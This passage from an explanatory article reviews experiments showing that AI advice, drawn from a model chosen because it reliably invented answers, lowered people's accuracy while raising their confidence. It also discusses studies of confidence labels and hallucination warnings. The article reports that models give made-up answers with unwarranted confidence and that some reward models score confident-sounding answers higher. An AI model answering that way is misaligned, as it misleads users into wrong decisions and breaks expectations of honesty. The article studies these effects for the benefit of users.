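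The researchers deliberately chose questions so that the model would get almost every one wrong. If its advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and they couldn't have told excessive trust from reasonable delegation. They asked about details that people rarely write about online, which a model trained on text is likely to invent, and used Step 3.5 Flash, which did so reliably. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest ones. The results therefore don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

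In later experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Across the groups without these payments, people working alone were right 27.5% of the time and people with AI advice 9.2% of the time. The table gives results from the last experiment, in which the advice appeared automatically. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

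| Group | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI advice, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI advice, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The group with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have abandoned answers they would have got right on their own.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI or payments, their average confidence was 30 and they were right 28% of the time, so on average they judged themselves well. With AI advice, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time.

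This helps explain why payments did so little. When rewards and penalties are equal, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI advice and payments reported an average confidence of 74, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. But in the last experiment they lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question. Payments did make people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice less often in the experiments where they had to request it, and they gave more right answers.

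Marcoccia and colleagues compare their results with earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and neither payments nor time pressure removed the effect.

AI advice doesn't always raise confidence, however. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment with 440 people in which advice labelled as coming from AI was linked to lower confidence when it contradicted a participant's own judgement, especially among those who rejected it. This is consistent with the film experiments if most people in them had no firm answer of their own. Advice can then supply one, and people may mistake having an answer for knowing it.

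Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. They also did not record whether participants looked elsewhere for an answer, or test safeguards such as warnings or source links, according to an IBM Think article based on an interview with Capraro.

### Do users prefer confident answers?

Companies might hesitate to train assistants that express doubt if customers prefer decisive ones, and there is some evidence that customers do. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, high confidence led to higher ratings of accuracy and generally to better impressions of the chatbot, but the effect was small, 0.15 points on a five-point scale. Some reward models also give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence. Yet in the survey, 79% of people considered it important to know when a chatbot is not confident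 about health advice, and 42% said so even for games and role-play. Asking the chatbot for its confidence was still among the least common ways of checking an answer.

The preference also changes once people learn the truth. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the reply was correct, the average impression of the chatbot fell by 0.81 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.63 among those who had seen low confidence. The researchers take this as a sign that people judge confident errors harshly, but part of the larger fall may be the loss of goodwill that the label had created.

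Ratings collected straight after each reply mostly measure first impressions, which favour confident answers. Users who later discover an error may leave without rating the reply, so the preference for confidence could look stronger and more lasting than it is.

Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should have models err on the side of expressing low confidence, because users consider following bad advice worse than ignoring good advice. That may suit questions about drug doses, but as a general policy it would lead users to ignore low-confidence warnings, since most answers with one would be right.

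### Does expressed doubt improve reliance or only reduce it?

Signs of uncertainty help people rely on a model appropriately if they lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, low-confidence labels lowered the ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. The labels were assigned at random, so this had to happen if people believed them. An earlier study they cite highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's text, and people then followed fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Another found that starting a reply with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" changes how much people rely on a model, and that the effect depends heavily on the exact phrase.

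A general warning can help some readers even though it says nothing about a particular answer. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people genuine and partly invented text, with or without a warning about hallucinations. The warning lowered people's ratings of the invented text but not of the genuine text. It probably prompted readers to compare the text with what they already knew, which would not help someone who knows nothing about the subject. Such a warning may also lose its effect if it appears under every reply. This is one reason to prefer what Yona and colleagues recommend, which is for a model to express doubt according to its uncertainty about each answer.

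How much accurate confidence scores help users depends on what users can do with them. Suppose a user gets all 100 answers from Model A or Model B, both of which are right 70 times, and has time to check 50 of them against a reliable source. With Model A, the user checks the 50 answers marked 50% and ends up with 95 right answers. Model B marks every answer 70%, so the user picks 50 at random and ends up with about 85. A user who can't check anything stays at 70 with either model, like the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, whose estimates improved but whose answers did not. With Model A, that user can still avoid acting on the doubtful half.
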